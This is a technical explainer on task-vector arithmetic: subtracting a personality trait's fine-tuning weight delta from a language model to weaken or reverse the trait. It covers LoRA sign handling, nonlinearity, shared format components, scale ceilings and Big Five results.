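# Subtracting a trait's weight change from a language model to obtain the opposite trait

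## Trait deltas and what it means to subtract one

Trait subtraction edits a language model by changing its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next words in a text. An engineer trains a copy of the model to show a trait, such as agreeableness, measures how much the training changed each weight, and subtracts those changes from the original model's weights. The aim is to make the model disagreeable without collecting disagreeable text and training on it. The model might instead become only a little less agreeable, or lose the ability to write sensible replies.

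### The delta and the edit

Engineers call the training step fine-tuning. A model that already works receives further training on a fairly small set of examples, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the replies in those examples. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the starting model and $\theta_T$ for the weights after fine-tuning on trait $T$. The trait delta is the difference between them, weight by weight:

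$$\delta_T = \theta_T - \theta_0$$

The edit adds some multiple of this delta to the starting weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\delta_T$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced both formulas and called the difference a task vector. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) applied the formulas to personality traits.

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the step. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the starting model unchanged, and $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly the fine-tuned model. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives $2\theta_0 - \theta_T$, which moves each weight as far as fine-tuning did but in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, its entry in the delta is +0.04, and subtraction puts that weight at 0.26.

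Papers often write the starting weights as $\theta_{pre}$, for "pre-trained", which can mislead. Sun and colleagues use that symbol, but they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models already trained to follow instructions. Their deltas therefore contain only the changes made after that instruction training. From here on, "starting model" means whichever model the trait training began from.

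Training produced the models at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, but not the model at $\alpha = -1$, which comes from subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues therefore describe negation as extrapolation. The new point lies on the straight line through the two trained models, but outside the segment between them. Training never measured or corrected the model's errors at that point.

The stretch between the two trained models is comparatively well understood. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the theory behind it. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to show linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss (the training measure of error) stays low at every point on the straight line from one to the other. This definition covers values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, but not $-1$. However, the subtracted model is exactly as far from the starting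 model as the fine-tuned one is, and fine-tuning usually makes small changes within a broad region of weights that all work about equally well. If that region extends in both directions, the subtracted model should still produce fluent text. It may not have the opposite trait, though, since a region of low loss can contain models of many different characters.

### Reversing an adapter

The delta of a fully fine-tuned model is as large as the model. Many researchers avoid this cost with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves it alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The working weights become

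$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 parameters, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million. The product $BA$ of the adapter's two matrices is the trait delta for that weight matrix.

It would be natural to reverse an adapter by flipping the sign of every number in its file. This does nothing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out the problem and give the remedy, which is to flip one factor and leave the other as it was:

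$$(-B)A = -BA, \qquad B(-A) = -BA, \qquad (-B)(-A) = BA$$

They flip the sign of $B$. *LoRAGuard* (2025), a paper on watermarking adapters, gives the same rule of negating only one factor, which can be either one. A script that negates both runs without an error, but the signs cancel and the resulting model has the trait at full strength. An experimenter could take this for evidence that subtraction fails.

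The double negation is one case of a wider freedom. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the model only ever sees the product, and that for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $g$ the pair $(Bg^{-1}, gA)$ has the same product as $(B, A)$. Setting $g$ to minus the identity matrix gives the case above. So the sign of $B$ on its own carries no information about the trait, and any arithmetic on adapters has to respect the product. The same caution applies to the size of the step: halving one factor halves the delta, while halving both leaves a quarter of it. (LoRA software also applies a fixed multiplier, commonly written $\alpha/r$, whose $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the edit.)

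Zhang and colleagues also cover a second type of adapter, (IA)³, which is reversed differently. It multiplies the model's internal values by a learned vector $l$, whose entries all start at 1 and so initially change nothing. To reverse the adapter, one replaces $l$ with $2 - l$, so an entry of 1.1 becomes 0.9. Changing that entry to $-1.1$ would wreck the model. For both types, one negates the change the adapter makes, however the file stores it.

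An adapter does not always contain the whole delta. For one of their comparison methods in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters along with the model's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and its output layer, which turns numbers back into words. Reversing only the adapter in such a setup would leave part of the trait training in place.

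### Deltas from one fine-tune and from two

The delta defined so far comes from a single fine-tune toward one pole of the trait. For agreeableness, that means training only on agreeable text. Sun and colleagues built ten such deltas, for the high and low poles of five traits, using 10,000 example dialogues for each delta. Having both poles is useful for testing, since the model trained directly toward the low pole is a benchmark for subtracting the high-pole delta.

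A two-sided delta is the difference between two fine-tunes of the same starting model, one toward each pole. With $H$ for high and $L$ for low,

$$\theta_H - \theta_L = (\theta_H - \theta_0) - (\theta_L - \theta_0) = \delta_H - \delta_L$$

Perin and colleagues compare their method against both designs. For ordinary task vectors, they fine-tune only on replies that show the trait. For contrastive weight steering, a method they take from Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, they fine-tune on replies that show the trait and separately on replies that suppress it.

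Subtracting a one-sided delta gives $\theta_0 - \delta_H$, which is only a step away from the high pole. Subtracting a two-sided delta gives $\theta_0 - \delta_H + \delta_L$, which also includes a step learned from real low-pole examples. Anything both fine-tunes taught equally, such as a habit of short chatty replies, cancels out in the two-sided delta. However, the two-sided design requires low-pole examples, and one could simply train on those instead. Success with a two-sided delta is therefore weaker evidence that the opposite trait was already present in the high-pole training.

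### What counts as the opposite of a trait

Much of the work on personality in language models uses the Big Five, the standard set of trait scales in personality psychology. The five are openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry, anger and low mood). Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, so psychologists describe people as high or low in agreeableness, for example, rather than sorting them into types. One common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items, each of which Sun and colleagues score from 1 to 5.

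Both ends of these scales describe recognisable kinds of people. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) builds its personas from adjective pairs such as insecure and confident, or anxious and calm, and reverses the neuroticism scale, calling it emotional stability. *PERSONA* (2026) describes low openness as a preference for routine, tradition and proven methods, and low conscientiousness as spontaneity and comfort with improvisation. A person low in agreeableness is also recognisable, as someone blunt, suspicious and competitive.

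Even here, the opposite trait can be defined in more than one way. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an existing prompt for low openness that begins "You are a closed person". The prompt also mentions a lack of imagination, which is uncontroversial, along with timidity, a lack of intellect and a dislike of being the centre of attention. That dislike looks more like low extraversion. If subtraction produced a model that was conventional, incurious and very sociable, it would have reversed the trait under a narrow definition of low openness, but only partly under this prompt's definition.

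Toxicity is a different case because its absence hardly amounts to a character. Ilharco and colleagues trained one model on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and, for comparison, another on comments scoring below 0.2. A comment in the second set could be kind, or it could be a neutral remark about parking. One can invent a positive opposite, such as conspicuous courtesy, but a scale that measures only toxicity does not score a courteous comment any better than a neutral one. The scoring instructions for malice in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) have the same limitation. A second language model scores each reply from 0, "trait not present at all", to 100. A reply full of active goodwill and a recipe for soup should both get 0, so the scale cannot distinguish the opposite of malice from its absence.

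Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a harder case because it has two plausible opposites. One is candour, where the model agrees when the user is right and objects when the user is wrong. The other is reflexive disagreement, where the model always objects. If a user says that seven times eight is 56, a candid model confirms it and a contrarian model disputes it. Contrarianism is arguably the more exact opposite, since the model's replies still depend on the user's opinion but in the reverse direction, though a model that behaves this way is useless. A developer who subtracts a sycophancy delta almost certainly wants candour, where the user's opinion doesn't affect the model's judgement of what is true.

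Researchers handle this differently, and most of the explicit choices come from work on activations, the temporary values a model computes while it processes text, rather than on weights. *Persona Matters* (2026) defines an opposite for each of its seven traits and prompts the model to show it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses negative prompts that only discourage the trait, for each of 240 traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) treat agreeableness, sycophancy and evil alike, contrasting replies that express the trait with replies that do not. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) takes the strongest position. To get a persona low in conscientiousness, it computes the direction for high conscientiousness and multiplies it by $-1$. That direction comes from 200 matched pairs of high and low sentences, so it is two-sided, but multiplying by $-1$ still assumes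 that the two poles lie on one line. This assumption is open to doubt because *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that behaviourally opposite traits were no more opposed inside its fine-tuned models than random pairs, after removing what the fine-tunes had in common.

Papers on weight editing differ on the goal of subtraction. Song and Zheng present it as a way to remove a behaviour. Perin and colleagues require only "decreased manifestation" of the trait. Sun and colleagues test whether subtraction induces the opposite trait. All three use the same formula, but a perfectly neutral model would count as a success for the first two and a failure for the third.

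### Three outcomes and a way to score them

Subtracting a trait delta can give a model the opposite trait, weaken the original one, or damage the model so much that trait descriptions no longer apply. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) helps separate the first two outcomes because it describes a neutral level as well as a high and a low one. For anxiety, a part of neuroticism, the high person worries and fears the worst, the neutral person worries occasionally and generally copes, and the low person is relaxed and not easily disturbed. If a developer subtracts an anxiety delta and the model now talks like the neutral person, the trait has weakened, whereas talking like the relaxed person would be a reversal. An incoherent model fits none of these descriptions because it repeats itself, wanders off the question or produces ungrammatical sentences.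 A model can also show a mixture of these outcomes, such as being somewhat calmer and somewhat incoherent.

The reversal ratio compares subtraction with direct training, which here means fine-tuning the same starting model on examples of the opposite pole. Let $S_0$ be the trait score of the starting model, $S_{sub}$ the score after subtraction and $S_{dir}$ the score after direct training. Then

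$$R = \frac{S_{sub} - S_0}{S_{dir} - S_0}$$

In an invented example, the starting model scores 4.0 for agreeableness, direct training lowers the score to 2.0, and subtraction lowers it to 3.0. The ratio is then $-1.0 / -2.0 = 0.5$.

A ratio of 1 means subtraction moved the score as far as direct training did, and a ratio above 1 means it moved the score further. A ratio near 0 means the score barely moved. A negative ratio means the score moved in the wrong direction, as when subtracting agreeableness makes the model more agreeable.

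The ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. If a chat model already scores close to 0 for malice, direct training can barely lower the score, and dividing by a tiny difference can produce nearly any number. The ratio is also limited by the scale used to score the trait. If the lowest score means "not present", a ratio of 1 may only show that both methods removed the trait. The ratio also doesn't account for damage to the model. A model that produces gibberish shows little agreeableness, so it could still get a good ratio. The ratio therefore needs a separate measure of whether the replies still make sense, such as the 0-to-100 coherence score that Perin and colleagues collect alongside the trait score.

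## Why reversing a weight change need not reverse the behaviour

Subtraction exactly reverses the weight change, but a trait is a property of the model's replies, which depend nonlinearly on the weights. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight line plus corrections for its curvature, and it shows when the behaviour should reverse along with the weight change.

### Odd and even terms

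Let $S(\theta)$ be the trait score of a model with weights $\theta$, for example its average agreeableness over a fixed set of prompts. Near the starting weights,

$$S(\theta_0+\alpha\delta) \approx S(\theta_0) + \alpha\, g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, a list of how fast the score rises as each weight increases, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how those rates change as the weights move. Subtracting the delta instead of adding it changes the sign of $\alpha$. This reverses the sign of the linear term, which contains $\alpha$, but not that of the curvature term, which contains $\alpha^2$. Higher-order terms change sign only if they contain an odd power of $\alpha$.

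If the linear term is $L$ and the curvature term is $Q$ at full strength, fine-tuning changes the score by $L + Q$ and subtraction changes it by $-L + Q$. These changes are nearly equal and opposite only when $Q$ is small compared with $L$. If $Q$ is positive and larger than $|L|$, adding and subtracting the weight change both raise the trait score.

An experimenter can separate the two parts by scoring the starting, fine-tuned and subtracted models. The odd part is half the gap between the fine-tuned and subtracted scores, and the even part is the average of those two scores minus the starting score. For example, if a model starts at 3.5 for agreeableness, fine-tuning takes it to 4.5 and subtraction takes it to 3.0, then the odd part is 0.75 and the even part is 0.25. If subtraction had exactly reversed the effect of fine-tuning, the subtracted model would have scored 2.5.

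Even terms arise partly because a network multiplies weights together as information passes from one layer to the next. Take a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $ab$ times its input. Changing both weights gives

$$(a+\Delta a)(b+\Delta b) = ab + a\,\Delta b + b\,\Delta a + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

Reversing both changes changes the sign of the two middle terms but not the last, which is the product of the two changes, just as negating both factors of an adapter leaves their product unchanged. With $a = b = 1$ and changes of 0.1, adding the changes raises the output from 1 to 1.21 and subtracting them lowers it to 0.81, which is nearly symmetrical. With changes of 0.5, the output rises by 1.25 to 2.25 or falls by 0.75 to 0.25.

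Damage to the model is mostly the same whether the weight change is added or subtracted. Training has already brought a good chat model close to a peak in fluency, where the gradient of fluency is nearly zero, so a step in either direction tends to lower it. Doubling the step doubles the linear effect on the trait but quadruples the damage from curvature, which is why a large subtraction can ruin a model that a small one leaves intact.

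Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, found this pattern in robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. They made a delta for each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted each one from a model that could perform all ten. At a coefficient of 1, five of the skills fell to a success rate of 15% or less, while the other skills kept 57.8% of their usual success on average. Three skills resisted suppression, and subtracting the other two deltas made the whole model collapse. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction cut success on the target skill by only 25%, so the direction mattered. At a coefficient of 1.5, however, every skill fell to 0% whichever delta they subtracted.

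A perfectly linear response would still not guarantee a match with direct training. It guarantees that subtraction undoes as much as fine-tuning did, whereas the reversal ratio compares subtraction with a different fine-tune. If $\delta_H$ and $\delta_L$ are the deltas for the high and low poles, the ratio in the linear case is

$$R \approx \frac{-g\cdot\delta_H}{g\cdot\delta_L}$$

If training toward the low pole moves the score by 2 points and training toward the high pole moves it by 1, the ratio is 0.5 even without curvature.

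### How close fine-tuning comes to being linear

The literature on linearised fine-tuning asks a related question about the model's outputs, $f$, instead of a trait score. The approximation is

$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \delta^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

for an input $x$. In theory it becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. For real ones it has a fair amount of support, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds an adapter method on the view that it holds empirically for pretrained language models.

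In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour when the linear formula describes each training update and the gradient of the output stays about the same throughout training. Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often met these conditions when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which the model could already do. Trait training resembles this, since a chat model still predicts the next words of a reply. But their tasks had only a handful of possible answers, such as "great" or "terrible", and a personality involves much more than choosing among a few words. Their results therefore give only limited support for expecting kernel behaviour in trait training.

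Staying close to the starting weights should help, because curvature matters less over short distances. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They then trained adapters on RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty cut the distance from the starting weights from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap in outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a sentiment task, a very weak penalty cut the distance from 2.52 to 1.59 but increased the gap from 2.79 to 3.40, and only stronger penalties brought the gap below its original level. A small weight change therefore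 suggests linearity but does not guarantee it.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the linearity assumption behind subtraction. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks, then applied the resulting weight changes to a linear approximation of the model. If fine-tuning had been linear, this approximation would have been as accurate as the fine-tuned model, but it was clearly less accurate.

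The smallest CLIP model started with an average accuracy of 48.4% on the tasks it was meant to forget. Subtracting a delta from the actual model lowered this to 24.0%, while the same subtraction in a linear approximation of it lowered accuracy to 14.8%. Both kept about the same accuracy on a control task. The non-linear part of the models' response to weight changes helped them learn tasks but hindered forgetting.

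Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic depends on weight disentanglement rather than linearity. A model is disentangled if each delta changes the outputs only for inputs that belong to its own task. They found this property in CLIP within a small region around the starting weights, and the errors grew once coefficients passed 1. Their definition applies to tasks with separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and of handwritten digits. Agreeable and disagreeable replies answer the same questions, so traits don't fit the definition well. Even where it fits, the definition doesn't restrict what a reversed delta does on its own task, so the model would still count as disentangled if the output there were reversed, blank or nonsensical.

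A model can also be linear without being disentangled. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) shows that a weight change $\delta$ can still alter a linearised model's output on inputs from unrelated tasks. To prevent this, the product $\delta^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ must be zero for all such inputs. If agreeableness training also made a model worse at arithmetic, and the model's response to the weight change is perfectly linear, subtracting that change should make the model less agreeable and somewhat better at arithmetic.

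Linearity also does not determine which behaviour replaces the one that subtraction removes. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that after a single step of gradient descent, the delta is exactly minus the gradient of the training loss times the step size, and that further training adds corrections for curvature. Subtracting such a delta therefore makes the training examples less likely. If the examples were warm replies, the model will give fewer warm replies and more replies of some other kind.

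### What replaces the warm replies

A hypothetical model has only three possible replies to a message: a warm one, a neutral one and a hostile one. It gives each a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. If the logits are 2 for warm, 1 for neutral and −2 for hostile, the model replies warmly 72.1% of the time, neutrally 26.5% and with hostility 1.3%.

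Suppose that fine-tuning on warm replies raises the warm logit by 2 and changes nothing else. Subtracting that weight change lowers the warm logit by 2. The table compares this with fine-tuning that raises the hostile logit by 2, and with subtracting a weight change that had raised the warm logit by 2 and lowered the hostile logit by 2.

| Model | Warm logit | Neutral logit | Hostile logit | Warm | Neutral | Hostile |
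|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | 1 | −2 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned on warm replies | 4 | 1 | −2 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Warm delta subtracted | 0 | 1 | −2 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained toward hostile replies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Warm-against-hostile delta subtracted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

Subtracting the warm delta mostly produces neutral replies. Warm replies become less likely, and neutral and hostile replies gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. Both become about 2.7 times as likely, so neutral replies remain 20 times as common as hostile ones. A bigger step can't change this ratio, so hostile replies would never exceed 4.7% of all replies, even if the warm logit fell without limit.

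Subtracting the delta that also made hostile replies less likely makes them more likely. At full strength, warm and hostile replies become equally common. With a coefficient of −2, the logits become −2, 1 and 2, and the model replies with hostility 72.1% of the time and warmly 1.3% of the time, exactly swapping the two original rates. Subtraction can bring out hostile replies only if the delta contains information about them.

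Ordinary training on warm replies supplies very little of that information, even though making one reply more likely makes the others less likely. If each logit can move freely, one gradient step changes the warm, neutral and hostile logits in the proportions +0.279, −0.265 and −0.013. The step lowers each unwanted reply's logit in proportion to that reply's current probability, and the starting model hardly ever gives the hostile reply. Reversing the step therefore raises the neutral logit about 20 times as much as the hostile one. If the reversed step is scaled so that the warm logit falls by 2, the probabilities become 5.1% for warm, 94.1% for neutral and 0.8% for hostile, down from 1.3%. Real models share weights between replies, so training on warmth could affect hostility through common features. The calculation shows only that the training objective itself gives little reason to expect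 this.

The example also shows a weakness in average trait scores. If a warm reply scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a hostile one −1, the starting model averages 0.71, subtracting the warm delta gives 0.22, and training toward hostility gives 0.58. The reversal ratio is about 3.6, although the subtracted model is hostile less than half as often as the directly trained one. Training toward hostility for longer would change the ratio (it takes an addition of more than 4 to make hostile the most common reply), but a loss of warmth would still lower the average just as a gain in hostility does. Counting hostile replies separately avoids this problem.

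### The component that opposed deltas share

Two fine-tunes toward opposite poles usually have a lot in common. Their example replies might have the same length, layout and conversational tone, and both fine-tunes teach the model to produce them. Write the shared component as $s$ and the part that differs as $t$:

$$\delta_H = s + t, \qquad \delta_L = s - t$$

Subtracting the high-pole delta changes the starting weights by $-s - t$, where $s$ is the shared-format part and $t$ is the trait part. Training directly toward the low pole changes them by $s - t$. Both changes include $-t$, but subtraction pushes the model away from the shared format while direct training pushes it toward that format, so the results differ by $2s$. If $s$ stands for short, chatty replies, the subtracted model may become long-winded and formal as well as less agreeable.

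The two-sided delta avoids this, since

$$\delta_H - \delta_L = (s+t) - (s-t) = 2t$$

Subtracting it changes the weights by $-2t$, and a coefficient of −0.5 gives $-t$ alone.

One can write any two deltas this way by setting $s$ to half their sum and $t$ to half their difference, but calling $s$ the format and $t$ the trait requires assumptions. The format must affect the weights in the same way in both fine-tunes. If the agreeable examples are longer than the disagreeable ones, part of the difference in length ends up in $t$, and subtracting $t$ will shorten the replies. The trait parts must also be true opposites. If the model learns hostility through different weights from those it uses for warmth, $t$ is a mixture of "more warm" and "less hostile", and subtracting it works only because the disagreeable examples supplied the "less hostile" part. Finally, cancelling $s$ in the weights cancels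 its effect on behaviour only where behaviour responds roughly linearly to weight changes.

The shared component can distort the reversal ratio even in a perfectly linear model. Let $a$ be the effect of $t$ on the trait score and $b$ the effect of $s$. Subtraction changes the score by $-(a+b)$ and direct training by $b-a$, so

$$R = \frac{a+b}{a-b}$$

If the shared format has no effect on the score, the ratio is 1. If a chatty tone makes any reply seem friendlier, with $b$ a third of $a$, the ratio is 2. The chatty examples used in direct training partly offset the drop in friendliness, while subtraction removes the chattiness and lowers the score further. If the format makes replies seem colder by the same amount, the ratio is 0.5.

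The angle between the two deltas gives an idea of how large $s$ is. For deltas of equal length,

$$\cos(\delta_H,\delta_L) = \frac{\|s\|^2-\|t\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|t\|^2}$$

If the cosine between the two deltas is −1, they are exact opposites and have no shared component. At 0, the shared component and the trait component are equally long. At 0.6, the shared component is twice as long as the trait component and accounts for 80% of each delta's squared length.

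Work on task arithmetic usually treats a cosine of 0 between weight vectors as ideal. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a training method that makes these vectors more orthogonal (closer to right angles) so that tasks interfere less. This suits combining unrelated skills, but opposite poles of one trait should ideally interfere as much as possible. Measured similarities among Big Five deltas are therefore relevant evidence about subtraction. Training on opposed preference pairs is one way to build the contrast into a single delta.

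### Floors and ceilings

Trait scores have a minimum and a maximum, so a model near one end has little room to move further that way. Bounded scales are roughly linear around the middle and flatten toward the ends. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper about human judgement, gives an exact version of this for ratings that follow an S-shaped curve, which bends upward below the midpoint of the scale and downward above it, whatever the scale's length.

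Equal and opposite pushes therefore produce equal and opposite changes in the score only at the midpoint. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for agreeableness and the score follows the standard logistic curve. A push of one unit upward raises the score to 98.1, while the same push downward lowers it to 87.5. An experimenter who saw only the scores might conclude that subtraction is more than twice as powerful as fine-tuning, although the underlying changes are the same size. Near the floor, subtraction would look weak for the same reason. The three-reply model also shows this effect, as fine-tuning raises its average score by 0.24 and subtraction lowers it by 0.48.

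Chat models often start near the ends of these scales. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured the Big Five in three small open models by having a second model score their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Their averages with different sets of questions were:

| Trait | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
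|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 | 96.2 | 75.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.5 | 97.7 | 92.4 |
| Extraversion | 58.8 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Agreeableness | 93.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| Neuroticism | 28.8 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

Only extraversion starts near the middle of the scale. Agreeableness can rise by only 3.5 to 7 points, depending on the model, but can fall by more than 90. Llama's neuroticism can fall by at most 12 points, which is too little to calculate a reliable reversal ratio.

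How far a trait score can move depends partly on the test. When Llama rated itself on a 50-item questionnaire, it scored 77.5 for agreeableness and 42.5 for neuroticism, which leaves much more room at both ends of the scale. A trait that seems unable to change on one measure may still be able to change on another.

A ceiling affects the delta itself as well as its measurement. If a model already gives warm replies nearly all the time, it can learn little about warmth from the training examples. The examples may still differ from its usual replies in length or layout, and training will adjust the weights to match. A high-agreeableness delta from a very agreeable model could therefore encode mostly changes in format.

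A chat model's agreeableness score is already near its maximum, which limits subtraction in both directions. The score could fall a long way, but the delta to subtract comes from training that could raise it only slightly. A delta from training toward disagreeableness should contain much more about the trait, but subtracting it can raise the score only a little. Starting from a model with a middling score would ease both problems.

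The robot experiments show the measurement problem in an extreme form. The unedited model already succeeded at the tested skills 85% to 100% of the time, so adding another copy of a skill's delta could barely help, while subtracting it could lower success to zero. A success rate also can't measure an opposite skill, because a robot that fails to open a drawer has lost a skill but hasn't necessarily learned to close drawers.

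### A theorem on persona negation, and its limits

Ma and colleagues also state a theorem on removing personality traits by reversal, but for edits to activations instead of weights. For each trait $i$, they take the average activations at one layer when prompting for the trait and subtract the average when prompting for its opposite. The result is a two-sided persona vector $v_i$, with direction $\mu_i$.

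They consider a model whose activations $h$ have been shifted toward trait $i$, and add a multiple of the vector for another trait $j$:

$$h(\lambda) = h + v_i + \lambda v_j$$

A negative $\lambda$ subtracts trait $j$'s weight change. Trait scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is 1 minus the score, so a high loss means that the trait is weak.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

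- Adding a trait's own vector brings its score to nearly the maximum, within a small error $\varepsilon$.
- For small shifts, the score depends approximately linearly on how far the activations move along $\mu_i$, with an error that grows with the square of the shift.
- Fine-tuning for a trait amplifies whatever component the activations already have along $\mu_i$, apart from a small remainder of relative size $\beta$.

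Under these assumptions, if the two trait directions are at right angles, there is a threshold beyond which subtracting $v_j$ keeps trait $i$ strong and gives

$$\mathcal{L}_j(h(\lambda)) \geq c_0$$

for some positive constant $c_0$. If the directions point partly against each other, the same result holds over a range of coefficients that includes zero, so adding trait $i$ is enough to suppress trait $j$ without any subtraction. If they point partly the same way, the theorem covers only small positive coefficients and gives no guarantee for subtraction.

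The conclusion is weaker than the word "negation" suggests. A loss of at least $c_0$ means that the score for trait $j$ is at most $1 - c_0$, and the theorem doesn't fix the value of $c_0$. If $c_0$ were 0.1, a model scoring 0.9 out of 1 would satisfy the bound, as would a neutral model or one with the opposite trait. The linearity assumption also covers shifts only up to a certain size, yet the result for right-angled traits is stated for every coefficient beyond the threshold, however large. The paper's experiments test how stable trait scores are when prompts are reworded, not whether the negation result holds.

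The third assumption is the one that mentions weights, and it gives a reason to expect weakening. It describes the shift from fine-tuning as

$$\Delta h \approx c\,\langle h,\mu\rangle\,\mu$$

where $\langle h,\mu\rangle$ is the existing component along the trait direction and $c$ is positive. Fine-tuning thus multiplies that component by $1 + c$. If reversing the weight change also reverses the shift, subtraction multiplies it by $1 - c$. With $c = 0.5$, fine-tuning raises the component to 150% of its starting value and subtraction reduces it to 50%, which is a weaker version of the same trait. The component changes sign only if $c$ is greater than 1, meaning that fine-tuning more than doubled it.

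Findings about shifting activations may not carry over to changing weights. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit inside one block of a language model. For small changes, the formulas are nearly the same, but a weight change produces an extra term from the block's final matrix, which a shift applied before the block cannot reproduce. A shift applied after the block can account for that term. The two kinds of edit can still express different functions, because changing the final matrix adjusts only what the block computes, while a shift after the block also affects the information that bypasses it.

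To first order, reversing a weight change reverses its effect on activations within a block. But a trait delta changes many blocks at once, and later blocks receive activations that earlier blocks have already changed. The combined effect therefore includes products of two changes. Subtracting the delta flips the sign of both factors, so the product keeps its sign. Such products don't arise in a theorem about adding a fixed vector at one layer.

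The theorems that directly address negating weights don't establish whether subtracting a trait's delta from the starting model would make the trait reverse, fade or be replaced by nonsensical output. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines the negated model as the fine-tuned weights minus the delta, which is simply the starting model, and proves that it makes larger errors on the task than the fine-tuned model. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) analyses a step past the starting model, $\theta_0 - \alpha\delta$, but its negation theorem only bounds how much performance can change on other tasks, not on the task whose delta is subtracted.

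## Big Five deltas: subtraction compared with training the opposite trait

Sun and colleagues trained the same model toward the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, so each subtracted model can be compared with one trained directly. Subtracting a high-trait delta lowered the score for all five traits, and for two of them it lowered the score more than direct training did. Subtracting a low-trait delta should have raised the score, but all five scores in their table are below the starting model's, although they write that the scores rose.

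### The training replies

The ten training sets come from Big5-Chat, a dataset that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *BIG5-CHAT*. They built it from 846,304 Facebook posts, each labeled with its author's Big Five scores, and from SODA, a large set of everyday conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the posts to get five "expert" models, one per trait, which can write like someone high or low in that trait.

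An expert model writes Facebook posts, not conversation, so they combined it with a general chat model. At each step both models give every possible next word a logit, and the two sets of logits are added:

$$z_{combined} = z_{base} + \gamma\, z_{expert}$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives the expert more influence. The general model writes the first five words alone, and the expert joins in after that.

Li and colleagues took one speaker's line from each of 10,000 SODA scenarios and generated ten replies to it, one for each pole of each trait. This produced 100,000 pairs of a line and a reply, 10,000 for each pole.

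The ten training sets are unusually alike because they share the same 10,000 opening lines and every reply comes from a person chatting in a social situation. This similarity would suit a two-sided delta, but Sun and colleagues subtracted one-sided deltas, which also contain whatever the model learned about answering as a person in casual conversation.

A classifier test suggests that a fair number of replies in each set also don't clearly express their intended trait. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on the Facebook posts, and it correctly classified 93.8% of unseen real posts. On posts by the expert models, it detected the intended level 80.4% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 78.5%, for neuroticism. The test did not cover the dialogues themselves.

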